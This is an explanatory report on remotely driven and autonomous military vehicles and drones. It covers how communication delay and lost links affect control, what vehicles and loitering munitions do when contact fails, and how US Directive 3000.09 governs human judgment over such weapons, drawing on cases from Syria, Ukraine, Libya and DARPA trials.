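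Twenty-two people took part, mostly in their early twenties, and the analysis covers 19 of them. After up to an hour of training, each person drove a simulated Humvee, a light military truck, along an 810-meter track with six turns. Drivers were told to go as fast as possible while staying on the centerline, because a military driver may need to limit the time in the open and follow the tracks of the vehicle ahead. The round-trip delay was about 0.9 seconds. The table combines the results for all 19 drivers under constant delay and expresses the area between the vehicle's path and the centerline as an average distance.

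| Condition | Time (seconds) | Average distance from centerline (meters) | Average steering-wheel angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 60.1 | 0.8 | 36.6 |
| Delay, no prediction | 63.4 | 1.7 | 44.7 |
| Delay, predictor only | 62.8 | 1.4 | 39.6 |
| Delay, blended version | 61.8 | 1.2 | 39.0 |

Delay added only about 5% to the time but doubled the distance from the centerline. The blended version removed roughly half of both increases and a larger share of the extra steering. It did not consistently help weaker drivers more than skilled ones.

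The small loss of time seems to conflict with the racing-game experiment, where nearly the same delay made some drives take three times as long. This is partly because Zheng and colleagues counted only runs that averaged at least 25 mph (40 km/h), which limited valid runs to about 72 seconds. Their drivers also had a road 10 meters wide with broad shoulders, and video at 20 frames per second instead of 10. On a narrow track between trees, the doubled distance from the centerline could cause a crash.

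Davis, Smyth and Mcdowell (2010), in *The Effects of Time Lag on Driving Performance and a Possible Mitigation*, also found that a predictive display helped drivers go faster, stay closer to the lane and feel less burdened. Kelly, Chan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental Validation of Operator Aids for High Speed Vehicle Teleoperation*, had ten drivers complete a difficult course three times in each of four configurations, and rated predictive displays and stabilized video among the most valuable aids. According to *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022), a simple display improved performance by 20% in an experiment by Dybvik and colleagues, in which 57 people maneuvered a vehicle into a marked zone with a 700-millisecond delay. People who described themselves as gamers improved nearly twice as much. The racing-game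 drivers saved up to 26% of their time when software slid the picture sideways to match their steering.

The display did not help in the simulated city, where the delay was 150 milliseconds, probably because the delay had done little harm in the first place. Much of the task also consisted of decisions, such as whether to overtake or let a pedestrian cross, and a forecast of the vehicle's own position does little to help with those.

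### Where prediction fails

Davis and colleagues found that a varying delay led to larger errors than a fixed one. Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference, but their delay varied by less than a tenth of its average, much less than in the earlier experiments that had found a difference. The delay on a military radio link in rough terrain may vary a great deal.

The accuracy of a prediction also depends on the software's information about the ground. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) notes that a slippery road or a crosswind makes predictions from a vehicle model less accurate, while predictors without a model take time to settle and therefore lag. On ice, the driver might see the outline follow the bend while the vehicle slides straight ahead. The paper calls the gain from combining the two methods insignificant. Zheng and colleagues measured a significant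 gain, but on a simulated dry track with a steering model fitted to that same vehicle.

Even a perfect forecast of the vehicle's position does not update the scene around it. A person walking at 1.5 meters per second moves 1.4 meters during a 0.9-second delay, and someone who steps out from behind a wall after the camera took the picture does not appear in it. This problem did not show up in the Humvee experiment because the simulator created the predicted view by moving a virtual camera to the predicted position, so every tree and wall appeared exactly as it would from there. Software for a real vehicle has to construct that view from old pictures.

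*Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) benchmarks existing video-generating models on predicting the future view. It notes that earlier attempts mostly addressed orderly environments and did not measure how accurate the predictions stayed over time in moving scenes. Unlike an outline, a generated picture can look sharp and current while showing open road where there is now a person.

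Prediction can also hide a failing link. If the return link stops, the software can keep moving the last picture forward for several seconds, and the driver may not notice that new pictures have stopped arriving. Displaying the age of the newest picture would help, and so would freezing the prediction after a set time.

### Letting the vehicle steer

Witus, Hunt and Janicki (2011), in *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications*, describe software that limits the errors a driver can make on a delayed link. It smooths the joystick commands, restricts the vehicle's speed and turn rate as the delay grows, and triggers an emergency stop when commands and video are out of sync. They combined these protections with supervisory control. If the operator only has to choose a point 100 meters ahead, a one-second delay hardly matters.

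In a 2016 US Army test, engineers in Michigan operated a modified Jeep by satellite at the Woomera test range in South Australia, with a delay of around one second (Aliotta, 2016, *Using long-distance control, Army tests robotic vehicle along challenging Australian terrain*). David Conger, who led the program, said that even a delay of 100 to 300 milliseconds makes direct driving significantly less effective, and that at one second the vehicle needs at least some autonomy. Another engineer reported that the Jeep found its own way and reached useful speeds with little operator intervention, although the team was still reviewing the data.

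The Jeep's sensors detected rocks and trees accurately but had trouble detecting ditches and potholes from far enough away to stop. The near edge of a hole hides the rest of it until the vehicle is close. Conger said the Army, unlike car makers, cannot assume a road without such hazards. Autonomy removes the problem of delay, but it can be weak at detecting one of the obstacles that make delay dangerous.

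Off-road software has improved since then. In January 2026, DARPA confirmed that RACER, its off-road driving program, had finished its final tests. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*, vehicles drove themselves across complex terrain without GPS or a previously mapped route in demonstrations for the Army and Marine Corps.

Good driving software reduces the need for manual control but does not eliminate it. In *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, a US Army Research Laboratory review, Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007) expect teleoperation to remain an important default mode even for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. When the software cannot get past an obstacle, somebody has to drive, possibly over a poor link and without recent practice.

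It can also take up all of that person's attention. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006) describes an Army demonstration, which moved from simulation to a virtual battlefield, where one soldier could manage several ground vehicles in calm conditions but only one during an attack. The number of vehicles an operator can manage may thus fall just when more of them need help.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

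The best-known combat test of an armed ground robot went badly, and lost radio contact was one of the main reasons. In Syria, Russia tested the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon and machine guns. In April 2018, Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Ministry of Defense institute, described its failings at a conference in St. Petersburg. Bendett (2018) summarizes the talk in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* and adds "if true" when drawing conclusions from it.

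Russian designers intended the Uran-9 to work up to 3 kilometers from its operator. According to Anisimov, operators could control it only within 300 to 500 meters among low-rise buildings, which is 83% to 90% less than intended. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* describes 300 to 500 meters as the average effective range. The curvature of the earth was not the limit, because antennas 2 meters high could have reached each other across several kilometers of smooth ground. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points to hills and buildings, which disrupt signals to ground vehicles much more than signals to high-flying drones.

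The short control range undermined the robot's purpose. Its sensors could identify targets up to 2 kilometers away, but its operators had to stay within about 500 meters of it, where the enemy could probably reach them too.

Anisimov also reported 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. Bendett writes that these made the vehicle practically useless, but the count alone doesn't establish that because it doesn't include the hours of operation. Seventeen brief losses would be crippling in one afternoon but might be tolerable over several weeks. The two long losses are more serious, because an armed vehicle that its operator can't control for an hour and a half can be destroyed or captured.

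Even a perfect radio link would not have made the Uran-9 effective, because its cannon fired late or failed, it could shoot only while standing still, and parts of its running gear were unreliable. Anisimov expected that unmanned systems would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years, except in limited roles such as storming fixed defenses. Russia and Ukraine have both used ground robots in combat well within that period.

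The report is more credible than an enemy's claim or the manufacturer's advertising because it comes from within the Russian military and describes the failures of a Russian weapon. But the many articles that repeat its figures all rely on the same talk, so their agreement does not confirm it.

### Stop, wait, retrace or continue

A ground vehicle that loses its link has to respond in stages, because the right time limit depends on who is steering. Suppose a person is remotely driving a truck at 40 km/h along the middle of a road 10 meters wide, and the link fails while the truck is pointing 5 degrees off the road's direction. If the truck keeps following the last command, it drifts sideways by about a meter per second and leaves the road after about five seconds, so a 10-second threshold for declaring a lost link would be far too long. The truck should start braking after perhaps half a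 second without a command, which would stop it in about 18 meters on firm ground.

A vehicle that steers itself can drive safely through a short dropout, so it doesn't need such an emergency stop. If a vehicle sometimes drives itself and sometimes has a human driver, its time limit should depend on the mode.

After the first stop, the vehicle has three main choices.

| Choice | What the vehicle needs | What could restore the link | Main danger |
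|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Brakes that hold without a command | The interference ends or the operator moves | The enemy finds the vehicle, or it blocks the road |
| Retrace the path | A record of its route and a way to locate itself | The vehicle reaches the last place where it had contact | Somebody has blocked, mined or started watching the route |
| Continue to a waypoint | A planned route and reliable obstacle detection | The vehicle comes out from behind the obstacle | Nobody can correct a mistake, and recovery may become harder |

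The best choice depends largely on what caused the outage, but the vehicle often can't identify the cause. If a robot has driven behind an apartment block, waiting won't restore the link unless the operator moves, but retracing 40 meters at 2 meters per second would restore it in 20 seconds. If a passing truck blocked the signal or somebody briefly jammed it, the link will return by itself, and turning around wastes time and exposes the robot twice on the same stretch of road.

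The Uran-9's record suggests a compromise in which the vehicle waits for a minute and then retraces its path. Of its 19 recorded outages, 17 ended within a minute. Under this rule, the vehicle would not have abandoned its task during those 17, and it would have moved during the two long ones. In this record, a minute without contact is strong evidence that the outage will be long, which supports setting the limit there. But 19 outages of one vehicle are too few to set the limit for another, and the published account does not record whether the Uran-9 regained contact by itself or somebody had to move closer.

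A minute is also too long to wait in some situations. A vehicle on a railway crossing should clear it before waiting. One that has just come under fire may be better off retracing its route at once, even if the link is likely to return in ten seconds. Planners can mark places like crossings on the route beforehand, but they cannot predict where an ambush will happen.

Unlike continuing, retracing keeps the vehicle on ground that has already borne its weight. This matters most for a vehicle that cannot detect ditches well. But the vehicle may have to reverse without a rear camera or with a trailer, and another robot may be close behind. If several robots lose their links at once and all retrace, they can block one another on a narrow track. Continuing makes more sense when the next open ground is closer than the last point of contact, or when another operator is waiting at the waypoint. If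 enough other robots are nearby, they can also form a chain of relays to restore the link without moving the cut-off vehicle.

### Tests under electronic attack

The US Army has treated radio performance as a central problem for its Robotic Combat Vehicles. It intended to send them ahead of crewed vehicles so that a robot would meet the enemy first, but this would also likely put the leading robot farther from its operators and closer to the enemy's jammers than any crewed vehicle.

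*Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (Douglas, 2021) describes an experiment in New Jersey that spring. Engineers put radios on Humvees and other vehicles and drove them through urban, open and wooded terrain, sometimes under simulated electronic attack. They also tried directional antennas, which concentrate the signal toward friendly forces and reduce the effect of jammers in other directions. An Army official said one purpose was to work out how much bandwidth each section of a platoon could have. Bandwidth matters because a link that can carry video from one robot may be too slow to carry it from four.

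The engineers were preparing for an experiment with soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, planned for fiscal year 2022. The Army's article calls the data valuable but gives no figures for range, delay or lost links. The article is evidence that the Army took the problem seriously, but without those figures it doesn't show whether the radios solved it.

The 2016 Jeep trial in Australia was part of a program called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE). It was meant to establish how the vehicle performed before anyone attacked it. In 2023, TORVICE became part of AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and a more demanding trial followed. Savage (2024) reports for the defense publisher Janes that it ran from September 4 to October 5 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Britain supplied two six-wheeled Viking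 robots, and the United States supplied a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with an autonomy system that the US Army had developed.

The unarmed vehicles stood in for robotic missile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles on long-range strike missions. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, aimed lasers at their optical sensors, and disrupted their positioning and timing. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and keep their network connected, and calls it a successful demonstration. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) says the purpose was to find and fix vulnerabilities. Neither statement reports how many missions the vehicles completed, how long they lost contact, or what they did without it. "Successful" could mean that the vehicles withstood the attacks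 or that the scientists learned how to defeat them.

Each of these attacks affects a different lost-link choice. Jamming the link starts the vehicle's lost-link routine. Disrupting satellite positioning can then send the vehicle along the wrong path when it tries to retrace its route, unless it can navigate by camera or by counting wheel turns. A laser that blinds the cameras makes it dangerous to continue and removes one of those substitutes for satellite positioning. A vehicle under all three attacks at once may have no safe option except to stop, and the enemy would then know roughly where it is.

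## Attacks that continue after the link is lost

Users can program an armed vehicle to carry on with a strike by default if it loses its link, but nobody can then call the strike off.

Militaries have long used weapons that attack without a link. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2021) writes that US forces have used weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades, including a radar-guided glide bomb used against ships in 1945. A fire-and-forget missile steers itself after launch, so its operator knows that firing is the last decision. A drone operator, however, often expects to watch the target and be able to cancel the attack until the final seconds. A lost link removes that chance, sometimes minutes before impact.

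### Four responses to a lost link

An armed drone that loses contact can respond in four main ways:

- Abort: it breaks off the attack and goes home, lands or comes down in a safe place.
- Loiter and wait: it circles until the link returns or its battery runs low.
- Finish: it completes an attack on a target that an operator has already chosen.
- Search: it looks for a new target and attacks what it finds.

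Many of these weapons are loitering munitions, drones that carry a warhead and destroy themselves in the attack. Loitering after the link is lost only postpones the choice of what to do next. A munition that cannot land has to come down somewhere when its battery runs out, so it needs a second default action to follow the loitering.

A drone is finishing an attack, rather than searching for a target, if a person chose the target, however much of the flying the software does. A drone that follows a chosen truck around three corners is finishing an attack. If the truck disappears behind a barn and the drone hits a similar truck that comes out on the other side, it has hit a target that nobody chose, even though the software may record the two trucks as one.

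### The US rule in 2012 and 2023

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator." A weapon could still finish an attack on a target the operator had already selected, but it could not search for a new one to attack.

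The Department of Defense left this sentence out of the 2023 version, which it has now been ordered to update. Other clauses cover much of what the sentence said.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded communications | No engaging of targets that an operator had not selected | No separate rule |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that can skip senior review | Those that meet the lost-communications rule | Those with no mode intended to work as an autonomous weapon |
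| Limits on an attack | The time that commanders and operators intended | The intended time and area, and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep within those limits | End the attack or "seek" more operator input before continuing | End the attack or "obtain" more operator input before continuing |
| "Specific target group" | Not defined | A discrete group, such as a particular tank formation |

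Dropping the sentence changed less than it might seem. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that did not meet the lost-communications rule needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 text, a weapon designed to choose its own targets once the link fails normally needs senior approval because it has an autonomous mode. Neither version bans such a weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

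The 2023 text is weaker in one respect, because its rule depends on which modes the users intend. For example, a software flaw might make a jammed drone attack a new target. The 2012 rule specifically required designers to prevent this, but the 2023 text covers it only through the general duty to keep the probability and consequences of failures low, with jamming and degraded communications listed among the causes of failure.

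In another respect the 2023 text is stricter. If a drone can no longer keep to the intended time, area and other constraints, it must end the attack or obtain operator input before continuing. The 2012 text used "seek" instead of "obtain", so a literal reader could argue that a drone with a dead link may continue after sending a query that nobody receives. Under the 2023 wording that drone has to end the attack, because it cannot obtain input. A drone that is still within those constraints may finish the attack without a link.

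| Response | Who chose the target | Position under the directive | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Nobody needs to | Allowed | The target escapes, or the weapon comes down among people |
| Loiter and wait | An operator, or nobody yet | Allowed | The battery runs out, or the enemy shoots the weapon down |
| Finish | An operator | Allowed within the intended limits | The scene has changed since the operator chose |
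| Search | The software | Normally needs senior approval | The weapon attacks something that no operator would have chosen |

The 2023 text exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. These include operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed bases from mass attacks and target objects rather than people. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* places Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone in roughly this category. Octopus is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, and the article argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths.

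An interceptor that nobody can stop once its link is jammed arguably does not qualify for this exemption. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to step in even when the weapon system fails, and the directive counts jamming as a cause of failure.

### When the target group scatters

An operator can select a group of vehicles without choosing each one. CNAS describes two-stage munitions that release smaller guided weapons over a group of targets, and each weapon selects its own target within the group. Approval to attack a particular tank formation therefore covers the individual tanks, at least while they are still together.

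The approval becomes doubtful once the formation scatters, as in Just Security's example of a brigade that launches its swarm 20 minutes after reconnaissance found the tanks. To see how fast the problem grows, suppose ten tanks can drive away at 20 km/h in any direction. Suppose also that the area holds one other vehicle per 20 square kilometers that the software cannot tell apart from them, such as another enemy tank, a friendly tank or a large farm machine. The last column gives the chance that a vehicle picked at random from the area the tanks could have reached is one of the original ten.

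| Minutes since detection | Area the tanks could have reached (square kilometers) | Expected number of similar vehicles | Chance of picking an original tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 10 | 35 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 20 | 140 | 7 | 59% |

The area grows with the square of the time, so doubling the delay quadruples the number of similar vehicles in it. A weapon that arrives after 20 minutes is in effect attacking any tank in the area, and under the 2023 definition a general class of targets does not count as a specific group. The brigade's swarm would arrive even later, because it only takes off at that point.

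Confining the swarm to 35 square kilometers would reduce the number of wrong vehicles it meets, but it would still meet one or two, and some of the original tanks might have left. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the swarm should be allowed to hunt for single tanks even within such a boundary, and whether the commander who approved the first attack would be responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war.

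However, another clause in the directive counts some homing munitions as semi-autonomous if their crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in view when the weapon starts searching for a target. The clause sets no minimum for that probability. A brigade whose weapons arrived after 20 minutes could argue that a 59% probability was the best it could achieve, even though four in ten attacks would then hit something else.

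A commander can avoid part of this dispute by approving an attack on the formation rather than on individual tanks. The swarm would attack only if it found most of the tanks close together, and would abort otherwise. This condition matches what the commander saw and decided, but the enemy could easily stop the attack by scattering.

### How long an approval lasts

Neither version of the directive sets a number of minutes after which an approval expires. The right limit depends on how quickly the scene could change in a way that would make the operator cancel. Suppose the chance of such a change is 2% per minute. The chance that one has happened is then about 1% after 30 seconds, 10% after five minutes and 33% after 20 minutes. An operator with a working link might see the change and call off the attack, but a weapon that has lost its link attacks anyway.

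An operator's approval to attack a fixed target can become outdated because the target's surroundings can change. A bus may drive onto a bridge a minute after the operator last saw the bridge, while the surroundings of a radar station in an empty desert may stay the same for hours.

The time limit should also start when the image was taken, which may be long before the attack was approved. If a commander approves an attack based on a 12-minute-old image and the drones then fly for eight minutes, the information is 20 minutes old when they arrive. A limit counted from the approval would miss the first 12 minutes.

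The 2023 requirement to keep to an intended area and other constraints lets commanders set more than a time limit. For example, an approval could lapse if the target leaves a military base. But some limits are hard to enforce without a link. A drone that has also lost satellite positioning may not be able to tell whether it is still inside the approved area, and its software may not recognize a school bus. A time limit is the easiest to rely on because an onboard clock usually keeps working.

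### Cases from Ukraine

Public reports of weapons attacking on their own rarely establish which of the four responses took place. Reports from Ukraine often concern terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone during its final approach. The operator can choose the target while the link still works, so later jamming is less likely to stop the attack.

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites reports that Ukraine's army uses loitering munitions that apply force without human approval in the terminal stage. That description fits two different weapons. In one, the operator marks a vehicle and the drone flies the last stretch alone, without a second approval. In the other, the drone chooses among several vehicles at the end, which would raise the problem of a target that nobody selected. According to CSIS,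 automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, but a drone that can recognize a tank is not necessarily allowed to select it as a target.

The US-made Switchblade 600 is a clearer example. Just Security writes that earlier versions of this loitering munition could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. Operators still flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, which left little time for the scene to change.

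In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators picked the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost its signal, its software could adjust the flight path, identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact. By this account, the drones were finishing attacks their operators had begun, with some freedom to choose targets within a group. Parked aircraft are far easier targets than moving tanks because they are unlikely to scatter in the few minutes before impact. Just Security does not report how many drones lost their signal, or how many of those hit the intended aircraft.

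According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition. It can work where radio control is impossible and can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

Analysts disagree about how autonomous the V2U is, and one CSIS paper is inconsistent on the question. Bondar and Mande first write that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The claim about the V2U's abilities also comes largely from Ukraine, which has good access to the weapon's effects but also an interest in how other countries see the weapon. Even a captured V2U could show only what its software was able to do. To establish that it selected a particular target itself, investigators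 would need a record of the flight and of the orders its crew gave beforehand.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most disputed case dates from 2020, when forces of Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish military support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces. The main source is the UN *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*, which sent the panel's final report to the Security Council. The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the key passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

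The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely attacked convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The passage does not establish that a machine killed people on its own, although news reports often treated this as the first time one had. The word "or" leaves open whether remotely piloted drones carried out the attacks, and "remotely engaged" could suggest that an operator was involved. A weapon that can attack without a connection did not necessarily do so in Libya. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, points out that the panel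 did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

The evidence was also indirect. The French defense site Theatrum Belli notes in *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* that the fighting and the pandemic kept the investigators from visiting much of the country, so they relied mainly on testimony and social media. The site doubts that anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. A witness on the ground would see the same attack whether or not a pilot was watching through the camera.

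The Kargu-2's manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Just Security summarizes STM's position as saying that a human operator is meant to carry out the entire precision strike. STM has an obvious interest in saying so, and a statement about how the weapon is meant to work does not show how crews used it in Libya. The published evidence does not settle whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously there.

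### A capable weapon under tighter rules

The software on Anduril's Altius drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate several drones, but crews reportedly leave the final decision to attack to an operator.

If that rule holds after a lost link, an Altius that loses contact before the final call has to abort or wait, even if it has found the target. It is less clear what it should do if the link fails just after the call. The reporting mentions both system design and standard procedures as the source of the restraint. A unit losing most of its drones to jammers could change its procedures overnight, but a restriction built into the software would be harder to remove in the field.

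### The CODE trials

Exercises can test these behaviors without endangering anyone. Between 2018 and 2019, DARPA ran the final tests of Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), software that lets several drones work together with little or no contact with their commander. DARPA (2019) writes that a drone that lost contact used to return to its last programmed mission. Drones with CODE instead share information and respond together to new targets and threats.

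DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) describes the program's aim as drones that find, identify and engage targets under set rules of engagement, all supervised by one commander. But CODE is meant for drones that are out of contact with their commander, who therefore cannot supervise them.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week test series at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones received their objectives from a human commander and began the mission under supervision. The testers then cut off communications and satellite positioning, sometimes for extended periods. The drones went on to search for and engage targets behind a simulated air-defense system, including both planned targets and ones that appeared only during the mission.

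A drone that attacks a planned target after losing the link is finishing an attack, but attacking a target that has just appeared looks like searching for a new one, unless the commander had selected it in advance. A general instruction to attack any missile launcher in the area would not count as selecting it under the 2023 definition of a target group. DARPA's accounts do not describe what the commander had authorized before the link was lost, so it is unclear how the directive would classify the tested behavior.

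At the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real drones flew with up to 14 simulated ones in four runs. The drones had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for, and the targets and threats were virtual. The trials are good evidence that a group of drones can divide up work and change its plan without a commander, but much weaker evidence about target selection. DARPA does not report how often the drones chose wrong targets, and the software did not have to distinguish a real launcher from a fuel truck under camouflage. The US Navy's air systems command took over the software after the program ended.

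### Jamming as an argument for autonomy

One military argument for letting drones attack without a link is that armies now depend heavily on them. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. If every drone aborted when it lost its link, an enemy with enough jammers could stop most of those strikes without shooting any drones down. Bondar and Mande also argue that waiting puts the United States at a disadvantage, because Russia learns from each engagement while the United States deliberates. They recommend that US forces gain experience in their own exercises first.

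There is a strong argument for letting drones finish a short attack after the link is lost. Suppose operators have approved 100 drone strikes and jamming cuts 60 of the links before impact. All 100 drones attack if the default is to finish, but only 40 do if it is to abort. The number of unwanted strikes that result from finishing depends on how early the links fail. With the earlier 2% chance per minute that the operator would want to cancel, the 60 drones carry out fewer than one unwanted strike on average if the links fail 30 seconds before impact, and about 20 if they fail 20 minutes before.

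Jamming is a weaker argument for letting a drone search for a new target than for letting it finish an attack the operator has already ordered. Jamming prevents the operator from choosing a new target, but a drone that searches only when jammed leaves that choice to software when conditions are worst for making it and the enemy has the most control over them. The jamming that cuts the link may also disrupt the drone's positioning, and an enemy who knows that jammed drones attack on their own can put decoys in their way.

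*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes such weapons but accepts part of the military case for them, that autonomy has real value where communications fail. It still wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. Such a minimum could allow a weapon to finish an attack after losing its link if the operator's earlier choice counts as involvement, so its effect would depend on whether that choice has to be recent.

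Commanders could also decide more before the link fails. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* compares this with the Aegis air-defense system on US Navy warships, where the commander chooses among programs with different levels of autonomy without approving every interception. It also describes a proposal by David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, for commanders to set the weights a machine would use to balance the requirements of the laws of war. Recording these weights would make it easier to hold the commander responsible.

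According to the article, such a program is not a complete solution. Weights bring back the problem of putting a finite value on a wrong strike, since a valuable enough target could outweigh any number of civilians unless the commander adds a fixed limit. The commander also has to choose the program before the drone reaches the bridge, without knowing whether a bus will be on it.

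## What doctrine and law require of the human decision

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to end an attack or obtain operator input when the attack no longer fits the limits the commander intended. This is the closest that US policy comes to setting a default action for a query the operator doesn't answer.

Suppose a commander approves an attack on a radar vehicle within ten minutes and inside one valley. After nine minutes, the vehicle drives over a ridge into the next valley. The drone can no longer finish the attack within those limits, so it sends the operator a query. If nobody answers, it has to break off, so silence counts as a refusal, as it does under management by consent. A countdown that let the drone continue unless somebody objected would not satisfy the rule, because an expired timer is not operator input.

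The rule does not limit how long the drone may wait for an answer or specify what it should do in the meantime. The directive's glossary does not define "engagement", so it is unclear whether following the radar vehicle with a camera counts as continuing one. Whether the drone has to ask also depends on how much the commander specified. If the vehicle stays in the valley but a bus parks beside it, the drone has to ask only if the commander's constraints covered nearby civilians and its software can recognize the bus.

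The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the clause limited only time, so a drone that followed the vehicle over the ridge in the ninth minute would still have complied.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In both versions, testing, training and procedures are meant to achieve what the clause describes. The 2012 version required these measures to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, while the 2023 version requires them only to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do.

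The newer wording is weaker but more realistic, because no amount of testing can ensure that software never fails. Suppose testers cut a drone's link in *n* independent trials, and the drone ends its attack correctly every time. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a perfect record would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the testers need enough trials that

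(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

The table gives the number of trials needed, all without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The directive names neither a failure rate nor a confidence level, so a program could call either 22 or 4,603 successful trials sufficient. The directive leaves the evaluation of major programs to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The calculation behind both numbers assumes that the trials resemble combat, but an enemy will look for conditions that the testers did not try.

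One rule for testing later changes to a weapon has become less strict. The 2012 text required tests of every new or revised "operating state", which would presumably include a new lost-link mode. The 2023 text requires those tests as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs, so the amount of testing depends more on one office.

For autonomous weapons that need senior review, three officials must verify before development that the design follows the terminate-or-ask rule. Before fielding, they review the weapon again. The checklist for this second review does not repeat the rule, but it does require evidence of how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including enemy action. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The rule would still apply to the weapon, but the three officials would not have to verify that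 the design follows it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the United States said it had not fixed a level because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. It added that the standard does not require manual control of the weapon; a person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

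A ship's captain who judges the situation and switches on an automatic gun for 20 minutes as missiles approach can therefore meet the standard without approving any individual shot. A drone operator who judges a single target, such as a truck picked on a screen, can also meet it. The standard does not require either weapon to send a query.

People often think the directive requires more than it does. In 2021, an Army colonel responsible for defenses against drones said the policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorize each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes the colonel and says this was wrong. In June 2026, a Defense Department official similarly told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous capabilities. But the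 directive also covers autonomous weapons and provides a way to approve them, and Patriot's automatic mode is hard to reconcile with "always."

The 2023 text requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, for example one that shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform by itself. The 2012 text also called for an understandable interface but did not give this example. The example addresses the kind of mistake that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003, when an order to make launchers ready caused an automatic launch.

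The 2023 text also lets more weapons skip senior review. One new exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles against other machines or objects. An armed ground robot that shoots down approaching drones by itself could qualify. Its operator must be able to stop an engagement, but the directive sets no time limit for doing so.

In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the Pentagon's own account of the revision, Garamone (2023) writes that the directive's core stayed the same and attributes the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, but considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

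### The revision ordered in 2026

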